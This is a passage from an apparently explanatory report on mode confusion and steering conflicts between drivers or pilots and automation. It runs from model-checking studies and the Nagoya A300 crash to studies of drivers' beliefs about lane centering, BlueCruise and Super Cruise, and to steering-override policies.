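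### Comparing the machine with the user's model

Whether an ambiguous state surprises a person also depends on what she believes. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, wrote down two sets of states and transitions, one for the machine and one for a plausible mental model of it. He then had a program feed the same events to both, in every possible order, and look for a sequence after which the two no longer matched. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking.

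In one flight simulator incident, the captain of an MD-88 airliner had to climb to 5,000 feet and armed the altitude capture, which should have levelled the plane off there. As the plane approached that height, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. With the capture disarmed, no automatic mode was left to stop the climb. The plane levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

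In Rushby's version of the pilot's model, once the pilot arms the capture, it stays armed until the plane reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot disarms it.

| Event | Will the autopilot stop the climb? | Does the pilot's model predict that it will? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms the capture | Yes | Yes |
| The plane nears the altitude | Yes, through the levelling-off mode | Yes |
| The pilot adjusts the climb rate | No | Yes |

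The program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had worked out by hand, which kept the capture armed until the plane arrived. The program found that this repair created a new disagreement. He corrected that and found another. After a further change, the two descriptions agreed in all seven states the system could reach. Designers who repair a single confusing transition by hand could easily create another without noticing.

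Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether the capture was armed could flip at any moment, and added a light that showed whether it was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the program reported no errors. However, Rushby had changed the test to compare the pilot's belief with the machine's state only after the pilot acted. A pilot who does nothing because he wrongly believes the capture is armed flies through the altitude and still passes the test. The revised test can catch errors of commission but not this error of omission, which is a serious gap when applying it to a driver supervising lane centering.

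The method has other limits, most of which Rushby states. He did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and he covered only a small part of human thinking. A pilot may have the right mental model but be too busy to use it.

### A lane assist in four states

The same comparison can be done on paper for an invented car's lane-centering system. A power button switches the system from off to standby, and from any other state to off. A "set" button starts the steering. If the software loses the lane lines, the system suspends itself, and it resumes when the lines return. A dashboard lamp is lit whenever the power is on.

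| State | Lamp | In a bend | If the lines fade | If the lines return | If the driver presses "set" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Does not steer | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off |
| Standby | On | Does not steer | Stays in standby | Stays in standby | Becomes active |
| Active | On | Steers | Becomes suspended | Does not apply | Stays active |
| Suspended | On | Does not steer | Does not apply | Becomes active | Stays suspended |

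Suppose the driver believes that once she has pressed "set", the car steers until she turns the system off. Her mental model doesn't include a suspended state. This model is natural to form because it is correct on every road with clear lane markings.

| Step | Event | The car | Lamp | What the driver believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She presses the power button | Standby | On | Ready |
| 2 | She presses "set" | Active | On | Steering |
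| 3 | The paint wears out | Suspended | On | Steering |
| 4 | A bend begins | Suspended, goes straight on | On | Steering, so the car will turn |

Her belief becomes wrong at step 3, but she cannot notice until step 4, which could be minutes later on a long straight road. In the notation used for the cruise control, active and suspended are two states with the same d but a different r, and the bend is the input x that reveals the difference.

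Lighting the lamp only while the system is steering would keep the driver from wrongly believing that the car is steering, but she could then wrongly believe that it will not. The lamp would go out at step 3, and a driver who saw it go out would take over. But off, standby and suspended would now look the same, so three pairs of states would look alike, as many as before the repair. Suppose she notices the dark lamp a minute later, concludes that the system is off, and drives into roadworks with yellow lines. The software picks up the old white lines, the system changes from suspended to active, and the wheel pulls her toward them.

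Two lamps, one for power and one for steering, work better, but the driver still can't distinguish standby from suspended. Only in the suspended state may the car start steering without a command. The designer can add a third signal for that state, such as a flashing lamp, or remove the state so that the system returns to standby when it loses the lines. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes where possible. But without the suspended state, the driver would have to press "set" after every gap in the paint, and some drivers would find that so tedious that they stopped using the system.

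Even perfect lamps help only a driver who looks at them, and at step 3 she has no particular reason to look. She would notice a sound or a vibration while watching the road, but where the lane markings are patchy, it might go off every minute.

### How wide is the definition?

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, surveyed the research and found that nobody had rigorously defined mode confusion. By their definition, it occurs when the user perceives the machine doing something relevant to safety that her mental model rules out, or failing to do something relevant to safety that her model requires. Her model may leave details open, so if she knows that she cannot predict when the system will resume, its resuming at any particular moment is not a mode confusion.

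They also distinguish four causes, which are useful for diagnosis:

- The user has wrong knowledge of the system or its surroundings.
- She simplifies correct knowledge wrongly and leaves out something that matters for safety.
- She misses an event because she could not perceive it or was not paying attention.
- She has the right model and has seen the event, but a lapse of memory or reasoning leads her to the wrong conclusion.

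The definition's drawback is its breadth. Bredereke and Lankenau look at the machine from outside, so two modes differ only if the machine may behave differently in the future. Any behaviour the user did not expect therefore puts the machine in a different mode from the one she has in mind, and every surprise that matters for safety counts as a mode confusion. This suits their purpose of having a computer find all such surprises. It is much less useful for explaining steering conflicts, because a misread lane line and a forgotten button would get the same name even though they need different fixes.

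A narrower definition fits steering better. A driver is in mode confusion if she is wrong about which state the system is in, or about the rules for how it changes state, behaves in that state, and yields to her. Camera errors do not count as mode confusion.

### Four cases

**The driver knows that the assist is on, and it follows an old lane marking.** This is not mode confusion, because she correctly believes that the system is active and that its rule is to keep the car between the lane lines. She would have learned nothing new from a perfect mode display. The error is in the software, which applies that rule to the wrong line because the camera misreads the markings, for the reasons given earlier.

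A driver who thinks the system follows the lines that apply, and has never considered that it follows the lines it detects, is arguably wrong about a rule. But a driver who has read the manual and knows that old paint can fool the camera gets the same push at the same spot, so confusion cannot be what causes it.

**The driver thinks lane centering is still steering after it has silently stopped.** This is a clear case of mode confusion (step 4 of the table). She missed the change, so her belief about the system's state is wrong, and she makes an error of omission by not steering. There is no steering conflict, because the system is applying no torque for her to push against. A conflict can follow only if the system resumes while she is correcting the car's path.

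Suppose a driver changes lanes without signaling and the assist resists. In cars like Kia's, the turn signal turns this resistance off, so it also works as a mode switch. Whether this is mode confusion depends on why she did not signal. If she does not know that the signal affects the steering, she is wrong about a rule, and her steering is a mode error, because the same movement would meet no resistance with the signal on. If she knows the rule but forgot to signal, she has made a slip, and she may briefly believe that the resistance is off, which is confusion caused by a lapse of memory. If she knows the rule and didn't bother to signal, she expected the resistance and is not confused.

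The torque on the wheel is the same in all three versions. A record of steering forces could therefore show that a conflict took place, but somebody would have to ask the driver to find out whether it involved mode confusion.

**The driver believes the assist is off, but it came on at ignition.** She turned emergency lane keeping off yesterday, but European rules make the system come back on at every start, so her belief is wrong on every trip until she turns it off again. This is mode confusion about the system's state, and it usually stems from a mistake about a rule, in this case the belief that her choice would last.

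The change of state resembles the one at Bangalore. She caused it by starting the car, but she started the car for another reason. Because Honda's lane centering has the opposite default, a driver with both kinds of system cannot learn one rule for what a restart does to the steering.

She may also take a long time to find out. Since the rules require a push only at solid lines, a careful driver could wrongly believe for weeks that the system is off, without consequence, and then feel the wheel move when she cuts a corner. If the car lights a lamp only while the system is off, she would have to notice that the lamp is not lit.

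Turning the system back on at every start is still a defensible default, because a driver who falls asleep benefits from it even if she wrongly believed it was off. A message about this default, shown the first time she pushes the off button, would correct her belief without removing that protection.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 from Taipei crashed on approach to Nagoya, Japan, after its pilots had pushed against the autopilot. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network. Japan's Ministry of Transport published the official findings in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

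The first officer was flying the approach by hand. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered the go lever as the plane descended through 1,000 feet. This lever on the throttles puts the plane into go-around mode, in which it abandons the landing and climbs. The commission held the design partly responsible, because a pilot can trigger the lever while moving the throttles normally.

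The thrust increased and the plane rose above its proper path. The crew then engaged the autopilots with go-around mode still on, so the autopilots were set to climb while the pilots wanted to land. The first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward on the captain's instructions, despite strong resistance from the wheel.

His push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail that raise or lower the nose, but the autopilot still controlled the horizontal stabilizer, to which the elevators are attached. Each time he pushed, the autopilot moved the stabilizer further toward nose-up, until it reached its full nose-up position. No warning alerted the crew to this.

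The plane's angle to the air then grew until automatic stall protection came on, which pitched the nose up further. The captain had taken the controls by then and decided to abandon the landing. The plane climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

One of the twelve factors the commission listed was that the captain and first officer did not sufficiently understand the mode change or the autopilot's override function. It added that unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual contributed. The rules were hard to guess. A warning in the aircraft's operating manual said that pushing against the autopilot could put the stabilizer dangerously out of position only in the landing and go-around modes. The same push on the wheel was therefore much more dangerous in those two modes than in the others, which is what Norman's advice would produce.

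Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident* instead classifies the accident as a conflict in goals between the automation and the crew. Both descriptions are correct. The pilots and the autopilot pushed in opposite directions because their goals conflicted, and the pilots kept pushing because they were confused about the override function. Had they understood it, they would have disconnected the autopilot.

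Confusion alone was not enough to cause the crash. Airbus had already issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had recommended the modification but not made it mandatory, and the airline had not installed it on this plane. With it, the pilots would probably have regained control by pushing on the wheel as they did, even if they were just as confused. After the crash, the French, Taiwanese, Japanese and US authorities all ordered the modification. The NTSB went further and wanted the autopilot to disconnect in response to a specified push at any altitude and in any mode.

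The commission also recommended better training, but thought there was a limit to how well routine training could prepare crews for rarely used functions in an emergency. It asked for a review of the automation's design that took account of how people behave under stress. Drivers get no such training, so the case for such a design is even stronger in cars.

Lane assistance in cars normally has no equivalent of the stabilizer, because it acts through the same steering gear as the driver. Software could still produce a similar effect. If a lane controller kept raising its torque while the car was off its planned path, a driver who held the wheel against it would meet growing resistance, and the car would lurch more when she finally overcame it. The torque caps described earlier limit how strong this effect could become.

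### Are steering conflicts mostly mode confusion?

Bredereke and Lankenau write that conflicts between user and automation are "often caused by mode confusions", although they are discussing a robotic wheelchair and give no count of such conflicts. The wheelchair's software steers around obstacles while the user holds a joystick, and a user who has not noticed the change of mode may fail to steer back afterwards.

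Applied to cars, the argument would be that a driver in a conflict with the system, meaning that its target course differs from hers, must have been wrong about which mode was active or what its rules were. Drivers can prevent or end a conflict, for example by signalling, turning the system off or steering firmly. On this argument, a driver who knew the mode and its rules would do so in time.

A driver can understand the system and still be unable to prevent a conflict with it. The driver at Mountain View knew that Autosteer was on, and on his second morning he probably had reason to expect the pull, but he still had to steer against it. The VinFast owner who reported about 30 incidents was in a similar position. A driver who moves out to avoid a child may know what the turn signal does but have no time to use it. In principle, each of these drivers could have turned the system off beforehand,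 but a driver who did so wherever a conflict was possible would hardly ever have it on.

Mode confusion can also occur without opposing torque, and the silent dropout is a clear example. Researchers who measured mode confusion by counting steering conflicts would miss these cases.

The claim that mode confusion causes most conflicts between driver and steering can't be checked for cars, because no one has the counts. In the airline reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, unexpected mode changes were only a small minority of the surprises. The claim could be defended under the wide definition, which counts any dangerous surprise as mode confusion, including those caused by misread lane lines or badly tuned steering torque. But that definition would no longer help an engineer decide whether to change the camera, the motor or the dashboard, and it would still leave out conflicts that the driver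 fully expected.

Mode confusion does make conflicts longer and harder to end, as it did at Nagoya. In the roadworks, a driver who knows that lane centering is on and that it gives way to firm steering can deal with the pull in a second or two, but one who believes everything is off has no reason to press the lane-assist button and may well suspect a flat tyre.

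## What drivers believe the car is doing

To learn how many drivers are wrong in this way, researchers must compare the system's state with what the driver believes at the same moment. The car can record its state, but researchers always have to infer the driver's belief from what the driver says or does, and each method misses some kinds of confusion.

### Measuring a belief

The simplest way to find out what drivers believe the car is doing is to ask them. A questionnaire after a drive can cover which system was on, how clear the display was and how sure the driver felt. Van der Ploeg and colleagues, who reviewed the methods for the Dutch research organisation TNO, note that questionnaires are easy to give to many people but that people may misunderstand the questions. Drivers may also misremember what they believed during the drive. If the car ran wide in a bend and the driver then worked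 out that lane centering had stopped, she may report that it was off, forgetting that she had thought it was still on.

Thinking aloud avoids this, because drivers say what is on their minds as they drive. But people rarely mention what they take for granted, so a driver who is certain that the car is steering has no reason to say so.

The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV put people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, paused the drive at certain moments and asked them which mode the system was in. This can reveal beliefs that drivers wouldn't have mentioned on their own. But researchers can't pause traffic on a real motorway, and drivers who expect questions will probably watch the dashboard more closely than usual.

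Eye tracking shows whether a driver looked at a symbol but not what she took it to mean. Heart rate and skin response can reveal strain, but a driver who doesn't know she is wrong about the car's mode may be calm. Errors and slow reactions are easy to count, but van der Ploeg and colleagues warn that tiredness or inattention can cause the same delays. A driver can also be wrong about the mode without making an error, for instance if she believes lane centering is on when it is off but keeps steering out of habit.

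They conclude that no single method is enough and describe a proposal by Kurpiers and colleagues to combine a test of what drivers know with records of where they look and how they drive.

SWOV distinguishes two kinds of confusion. In general mode confusion, the driver does not understand how the system works or what she is supposed to do. In transient mode confusion, she does not know whether the system is on. A questionnaire can find general confusion at any time, but transient confusion may last only a few seconds.

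### Is it on?

Banks and Stanton (2015), in *Discovering driver-vehicle coordination problems in future automated control systems*, observed both a mode error and an automation surprise in a study of only two drivers. Both drivers had advanced training. They drove a prototype that could steer and control its speed along 16 miles of the A46 between Coventry and Warwick, talking as they drove, with an expert in the passenger seat. One had used the system for some hours the week before, while the other had received only a brief introduction and seen pictures of the display.

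The novice missed the lines on the display that showed the system's state and thought it was on when it was off. The expert pointed this out, and the novice decided to press the brake and start again. The experienced driver was at ease until the car did something unexpected. The driver then asked "What happened there?" and watched the car more closely afterwards. Banks and Stanton write that the driving appeared flawless and that they found these problems only in the commentaries.

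They also claim that mode error is less relevant to driving because drivers quickly learn the system's states. Evidence from two drivers can't support this claim or the earlier one that experienced users are more prone to surprise, since any difference between the two could come from their personalities or from what happened on the road that day.

Later studies of the Tesla Model S, summarised by van der Ploeg and colleagues, count against the claim about mode error. The researcher Mica Endsley kept a record of her own driving for six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and Autosteer sat directly below the turn-signal lever, and several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. In a 2020 road study by Wilson and colleagues, several drivers believed the car was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither.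 They often found out from the researchers or the car's movement rather than the display. One man noticed that a large blue symbol was missing from the dashboard only after he realised he was steering the car himself.

None of the confusion in these Tesla studies led to a hazard, but the drivers in Wilson's study had researchers in the car to correct them.

### The BMW and its manual

Van der Ploeg and colleagues also looked for sources of mode confusion in a production car, a BMW 740d. Its modes range from manual driving to Personal Pilot, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. They used the owner's manual to draw a diagram of these modes, much like the tables of states in the previous section, and then drove the car near Düsseldorf to check the diagram.

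The drivers misunderstood how to start hands-free driving. The manual says the car offers this mode automatically when conditions allow, so they expected the car to switch by itself. In fact, the dashboard shows the word "ready", and the car switches only when the driver lets go of the wheel. The ordinary assisted mode requires the driver to keep her hands on the wheel, so letting go is a mistake unless "ready" is showing.

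The manual also describes green lights on the steering wheel that show when assisted driving is active. The testers had turned this option on, but the wheel lit up only to prompt the driver to take over.

A second misunderstanding came as Personal Pilot was ending. It had been on for a few seconds when the queue ahead sped up and the car told the driver to take control at once. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but nothing happened because he was touching the wheel only lightly, and in Level 3 the car ignores the accelerator until it detects a proper grip. He knew which mode the car was in and that he had to take over, but he misunderstood how the system works. The car was following UN Regulation 157, which allows the accelerator to end a Level 3 system only if the driver is holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that a sound could tell the driver to grip the wheel,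 which would not require changing the rule.

On another stretch, with roadworks ahead, the message "Personal Pilot ending soon" appeared without a countdown. The driver thought it was an early reminder, but then an alarm sounded for him to take over. He was watching the road and responded promptly. A driver reading her phone might have thought "soon" meant she had time to keep reading.

These tests had no sample of ordinary drivers, and the testers were looking for problems, so the results can't show how often such misunderstandings happen. But the testers had studied the manual far more closely than most owners will, and if it misled them, owners have little chance of working out the rules from it.

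### Sixteen drivers and two displays

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, tested whether a better display would help. They ran the study on a city highway in Gothenburg with 16 people aged 23 to 70, whose own cars all had adaptive cruise control. The test car was a Volvo with a real Level 2 system and a simulated Level 3 one. When the participant switched on Level 3, a hidden driver in the back took over, much as in Dong and colleagues' study near Eindhoven.

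Each participant drove for about 45 minutes and saw two displays, in random order. An earlier study had found that the first could mislead drivers. The researchers designed the second to make the car's abilities and the driver's duties clearer. Before the drive, participants were told that Level 2 needed constant supervision and that Level 3 did not, but worked only on certain stretches of road.

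They made 64 errors between them. The table adds up the paper's counts for each display.

| Kind of error | First display | Redesigned display | Drivers who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, such as not taking over correctly when asked | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Commission, such as trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Mode confusion | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 31 | 33 | |

Because the errors persisted with the better display, Novakazi and colleagues conclude that the drivers' preconceptions were a major cause. Some drivers' comments fit this conclusion. One had read about Level 3 and expected it to work in the city. Another thought it would work "anywhere, everywhere", although the instructions had ruled this out.

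The comparison between displays is the most useful evidence, and it is disappointing for anyone who hoped a redesign would be enough, but it is thin. Five people made all 37 errors of commission, an average of more than seven each, so one driver repeatedly pressing the same buttons could account for a large share of them. The redesigned display may also have been only slightly better than the first, in which case its failure is weak evidence of how a really good display would perform.

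The researchers' analysis of causes is weaker still. Using the videos, commentaries and interviews, they assigned each error to one of four sources: the driver's understanding of the system's purpose, her expectations from media reports and similar sources, her experience with other systems, or her trust in the system in a given situation. All four concern the driver's thinking. An unclear display was not an option, so the researchers could not have attributed any error to one. They attributed 24 of the 25 cases of mode confusion to a misunderstanding of the system's purpose. Yet one of the drivers who let go of the wheel in Level 2 complained that "it's not clear when it wants to help me", which could just as well be a complaint about the display.

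The cases of mode confusion also differed in how dangerous they were. Some drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2, which could end in a crash. Others held the wheel and watched the road in Level 3, as though they still had to supervise, which is safe but means they don't benefit from the system. The paper doesn't give separate numbers for the two kinds of mistake.

Both errors of omission occurred when drivers had to press buttons on the wheel to take over from Level 3 but moved their hands on the rim instead, assuming they had not been holding it properly. In two other cases, which the researchers counted as errors of commission, drivers repeatedly tried to override the steering because they had not understood how much of the driving the system would do. Those two cases are the closest in the study to a steering conflict.

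*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) draws on four studies, including an online survey in four countries, to describe how drivers' earlier beliefs shape their understanding of their cars. The fourth study also used a hidden driver to simulate Levels 2 and 3, but it may well be the same Gothenburg drive, so it should not count as separate support.

### Do owners know what their cars have?

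To know whether a system is on, a driver must first know that her car has it. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 Americans who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. They chose models and trim levels that came standard with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assist, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue.

Of these drivers, 17.1 percent said that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 percent said that it had no lane keeping assist. Yet slightly more of them were very or fully sure of their answer about lane keeping assist (77.5 percent) than about adaptive cruise control (73.4 percent).

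This matters for steering because lane keeping assist works without the driver starting it. A driver who thinks her car doesn't have it may still feel it push the wheel and not know why, whereas she will not notice cruise control if she never turns it on.

Most of the survey's results are limited by the fact that every car in it was supposed to have both systems, so the right answer was always yes. A driver who knew nothing about her car but assumed that modern cars have everything would have scored perfectly. The survey also could not detect drivers who believe their car has a system it lacks, and those drivers are in more danger because they may rely on it.

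The same limitation makes the finding on age hard to interpret. About 61 percent of owners of 2021 models were right about lane keeping assist, compared with over 90 percent for 2025 models. Mohammad and colleagues call this nearly a doubling, but it is an increase of about half. Newer displays may be clearer, as they suggest, but owners of newer cars may also be more likely to say yes.

The catalogue describes models and trims, not individual cars, so some apparent mistakes may be correct answers about unusual cars. The participants came from an online panel and were younger than typical new-car buyers. Mohammad and colleagues think the participants probably knew more than the average owner.

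Drivers who were right and confident most often gave "I used it" as a reason. Those who were wrong and unsure said unusually often that they had never tried the system or that they had received no information about it. Mohammad and colleagues therefore suggest a guided first try at the dealer's or in the car. This sounds sensible, but the survey can't show that trying a system teaches people that they have it. The cause could run the other way, since an owner who doesn't know that her car has a system is unlikely to try it.

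Strictly speaking, the survey did not measure mode confusion, because a driver can know that her car has lane keeping assist without knowing whether it is on.

### What Ford learned from its own tests

Carmakers run their own studies of what drivers believe, but the public seldom sees them. Some of Ford's became public because the company had to submit documents to NHTSA, which was investigating its hands-free system, BlueCruise. The public versions are partly redacted, but the Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (2026) draws on hundreds of unredacted pages.

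In June 2018 Ford studied Super Cruise, the hands-free system made by its rival General Motors. More than 40 people drove a Cadillac CT6 with the system on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan, and then answered questions. In 2019 Ford tested its own system, then in development, on Highway 101 in California.

| | GM's Super Cruise, 2018 | Ford's system in development, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly believed that the system would steer the car back if it strayed out of its lane | 25% | 60% |
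| First warning to take over | 80% did not notice a flashing green light | 10% did not respond to the first prompts |
| Other finding | Drivers worried about becoming complacent or lazy | More than half did not press the correct cruise-control button |

The belief in the first row is the most worrying because it leads directly to an error of omission. If the steering fails and the car drifts out of its lane, a driver who expects the system to bring it back will wait. Ford concluded in a 2019 presentation that drivers still did not understand that returning the car to its lane was their job.

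The mistake is understandable. Lane keeping assist is designed to push a car back when it drifts, and some drivers may have known this and assumed that a more advanced system must do at least as much. This is only a guess, because The Wall Street Journal does not report why they believed it.

The two columns can't be used to rank Ford and GM because the cars, roads and years differed. The warning figures also measure different things, since a driver can respond to a later prompt without having noticed the first light. In the GM test, drivers noticed the additional, later warnings. The samples were also small. If 40 people answered the question about Super Cruise, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percent from sampling error alone.

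Ford probably did not deliberately exaggerate the 2018 results. It had an interest in finding fault with a competitor, but it wanted the results to guide its own design, and a year later it recorded a worse figure for itself.

GM replied that the 2018 study does not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving, and that its system had proved itself over 800 million miles. The first point is fair, since the car was a 2018 model and the technology was new to nearly everyone. The mileage is irrelevant to what drivers believe, because a driver whose steering never fails can cover thousands of miles with a false belief about what happens when it does.

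Ford said that it had refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before BlueCruise went on sale in 2021, and that a camera now warns drivers who look away from the road. It also said that in tests before the launch, nearly all novices showed an "understanding of critical components" after a single drive. Since then, Ford said, it had found no signs of driver confusion in customer feedback or its own research.

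Quick learning is plausible and is the best reply to the 2019 figures. But Ford's claim does not specify whether the critical components included who steers the car back when it strays. A driver who answers correctly after a test drive may also forget the answer within a year. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator could explain settings they had failed to use when they needed them. Novakazi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of people with new cars, in which longer use alone did not guarantee better understanding.

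### The BlueCruise investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation after two fatal crashes in 2024 in which cars using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles. In 2025 it said that the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at night and at highway speed appeared to have been a factor in the crashes and in several near misses. The driver's beliefs matter to this detection failure only because a driver who trusts the car to brake may not brake herself.

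According to The Wall Street Journal, NHTSA had received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other automated features. Ford said about three dozen involved crashes, nine of them with hands-free BlueCruise. Since 2021, Ford had reported 32 crashes, three of them fatal, in which it suspected its automated driving technology was on. These figures don't measure how many drivers were confused. A report may describe a fault, an annoyance or a misunderstanding, and the person who filed it may not know which.

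The investigation was still open when the article appeared in early 2026.

### The Ohio crash

In May 2025 a Ford F-150 pickup left I-75 by an exit ramp near Toledo, Ohio, hit a guardrail and came to rest upside down. The driver needed surgery. His wife, a Ford engineer, was in the passenger seat.

The driver's wife told Ford that the couple had been using BlueCruise. According to Ford's first report to NHTSA, she said that the truck had begun to drift out of its lane and that the system would not turn off when her husband tried to disable it. The couple said that he tapped the brakes to slow down for the exit and the truck accelerated instead. He told a court that the cruise control had malfunctioned.

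Ford later told NHTSA that, according to data from the truck, the driver had turned off the cruise control before the crash and pressed the accelerator all the way down. The company told The Wall Street Journal that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control had been active in the last 20 seconds.

Much of both accounts could be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose that the driver tried to switch the system off, that it did switch off, and that he then pressed the accelerator, thinking it was the brake. The truck would surge forward just when he expected it to slow down. He could easily conclude that BlueCruise was still on and not responding to him, which would have been mode confusion.

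He could also have known that the system was off, pressed the wrong pedal and decided only afterwards that the cruise control must have caused the crash. The truck's data would be the same in both cases, because they record the pedals and the modes. They may show that BlueCruise did not accelerate the truck, but they can't show that the driver knew it was off. Ford nevertheless told The Wall Street Journal that "any confusion involved in the accident was related to the driver's pedal application" and not to BlueCruise.

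His wife's account is not enough either. She could see what he did and hear what he said, but she had to infer what he believed, and the report NHTSA received was Ford's summary of her words. Ford and the driver also had something at stake, since Ford was under investigation and he was contesting a traffic ticket. He later paid a fine on a reduced charge, but people accept reduced charges for many reasons, so the fine doesn't show what the truck did.

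It would help to know what the dashboard showed in those 20 seconds and what the driver said about it before anyone told him what the data contained. A malfunction that left no trace in the data is also possible, though a full press of the accelerator is a simpler explanation for why the truck sped up.

### Poor displays or wrong preconceptions?

The two main explanations for this confusion are that the car does not show clearly enough what it is doing, and that drivers already hold mistaken beliefs that no display can easily correct.

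The best evidence on displays comes from an experiment that involved no driving. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed videos of dashboards for seven systems to 37 employees of BASt, the German federal road research institute, none of whom worked in automotive engineering. One group saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode hands-off" and, for most systems, a short reminder of the driver's role, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw the same symbols with marketing-style names, such as "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders.

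| Question | Descriptive names and reminders | Marketing names only |
|---|---|---|
| What is your role? | 73% correct | 50% correct |
| Who does which part of the driving? | 68% correct | 53% correct |
| What may you do in general? | 68% correct | 51% correct |
| Which particular activities are allowed? | 53% correct | 44% correct |

The first three differences are larger than chance would easily explain, but the last is not. The advantage was particularly clear for hands-free Level 2 driving. This is encouraging because drivers can most easily come to believe the car has taken over responsibility when they let go of the wheel in that mode.

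But the reminders nearly stated the answers to the questions, and people watching a video had nothing to do but read them. Even so, more than a quarter of the answers about the driver's role were wrong. The experiment also changed names and reminders together, so it can't show which of them helped.

The redesigned display in Gothenburg also told drivers more about their duties, but it did not reduce the total number of errors. The simplest explanation for the different results is that a driver in traffic reads less than a person at a computer. The Gothenburg study may also have been too small to reveal a modest improvement.

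SWOV's distinction helps show where each explanation applies. Transient confusion, about whether the system is on, is largely a display problem. The Southampton novice missed some lines, Wilson's driver noticed the missing blue symbol too late, and four out of five people in the Cadillac did not see the green light. A preconception hardly explains why someone overlooks a light, although a driver who assumes the system stays on has less reason to check.

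General confusion about what the system can do and what it leaves to the driver is harder to fix with a display. A lamp that shows the car is steering can't easily show what the car will do if it later strays out of its lane. Drivers rely instead on what they have read, what their last car did or what the system's name suggests. Singer and colleagues, cited by Novakazi and colleagues, found that branding and training materials influenced what drivers expected of a system. Companies choose both, so a driver's misconception is not always the driver's fault.

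Neither explanation fits the BMW case well. The driver who pressed the accelerator with no effect had studied the manual and knew that Personal Pilot was ending. He was wrong because the car followed a rule few people would guess. The easiest remedy may be to change the rule, or at least to have the car make a sound when a driver breaks it.

To separate the effect of the display from the effect of drivers' preconceptions, researchers would have to give some drivers an accurate description of the system and show others the usual advertising, then have half of each group drive with the better display. All participants in Gothenburg received the same instructions, and the BASt study did not involve any driving.

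## When the driver takes over by steering

Drivers often change the state of their steering assistance without pressing a button. When a driver turns the wheel to avoid a pothole or leave more room beside a truck, the assistance gives way. Depending on the make of car, it may stay off until she switches it on again, come back by itself, or keep steering with her the whole time.

### Three policies

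Suppose a driver is travelling at 110 km/h in the left lane of a motorway, with lane centering on. She catches up with a truck in the next lane whose wheels are touching the line between the two lanes. She steers 0.4 metres to the left, staying inside her lane, and holds that position until she has passed the truck. Then she relaxes her hands, and a moment later the road bends to the right.

| After she steers, the assistance | Systems that did this in 2023–24 | What she must notice | Mistake it invites |
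|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels until she switches it on again | Tesla Autopilot | It has stopped | She waits for the car to take the bend |
| Suspends and resumes by itself | GM Super Cruise | It has stopped, and when it comes back | She waits for the car to take the bend, or the wheel moves when she thinks she is steering alone |
| Stays active and cooperates | Ford BlueCruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist | It is still on | She takes its pull for a fault, or relaxes too early |

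*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) classified the systems in the table for a survey of owners. Carmakers can change this behaviour with a software update, so a 2026 car of the same make may differ.

Cancelling leaves the driver little time to notice a mistake. If her car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.5, she has 0.45 metres to spare on the left. With no one steering, a car entering a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres would reach the left line in √(2 × 0.45 / 0.93), or about 1.0 seconds. She would still be passing the truck, with the least attention to spare for the dashboard, when she needed to notice that the assistance had stopped.

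*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), a summary of the survey by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that GM's Super Cruise resumes only after the driver has returned the car to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes only after a lag. A driver who relaxes while still 0.4 metres off centre has not met the first condition, so she enters the bend without assistance, as in the Tesla, but with better reason to expect it. Honda's lane centering also belongs in this row because it suspends itself when the driver turns the wheel quickly.

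Mueller and colleagues call the third policy cooperative steering. At a minimum, lane centering must stay on while the driver steers within the lane. In the example, the car moves back to the middle when she relaxes and then follows the bend. If she relaxes too soon, the car moves 40 centimetres closer to a truck that is still beside her, which is unpleasant but leaves her more time than she would have if nobody were steering in a bend.

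Cooperation looks best here because the software detects the same lane that the driver is following. In the roadworks it doesn't, so a system that stayed active could keep pulling toward the old white lines for as long as the camera detected them, whereas one that cancelled would stop steering after the driver's first firm movement. The minimum definition doesn't specify what a cooperative system should do once the driver crosses a line.

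### When only the steering stops

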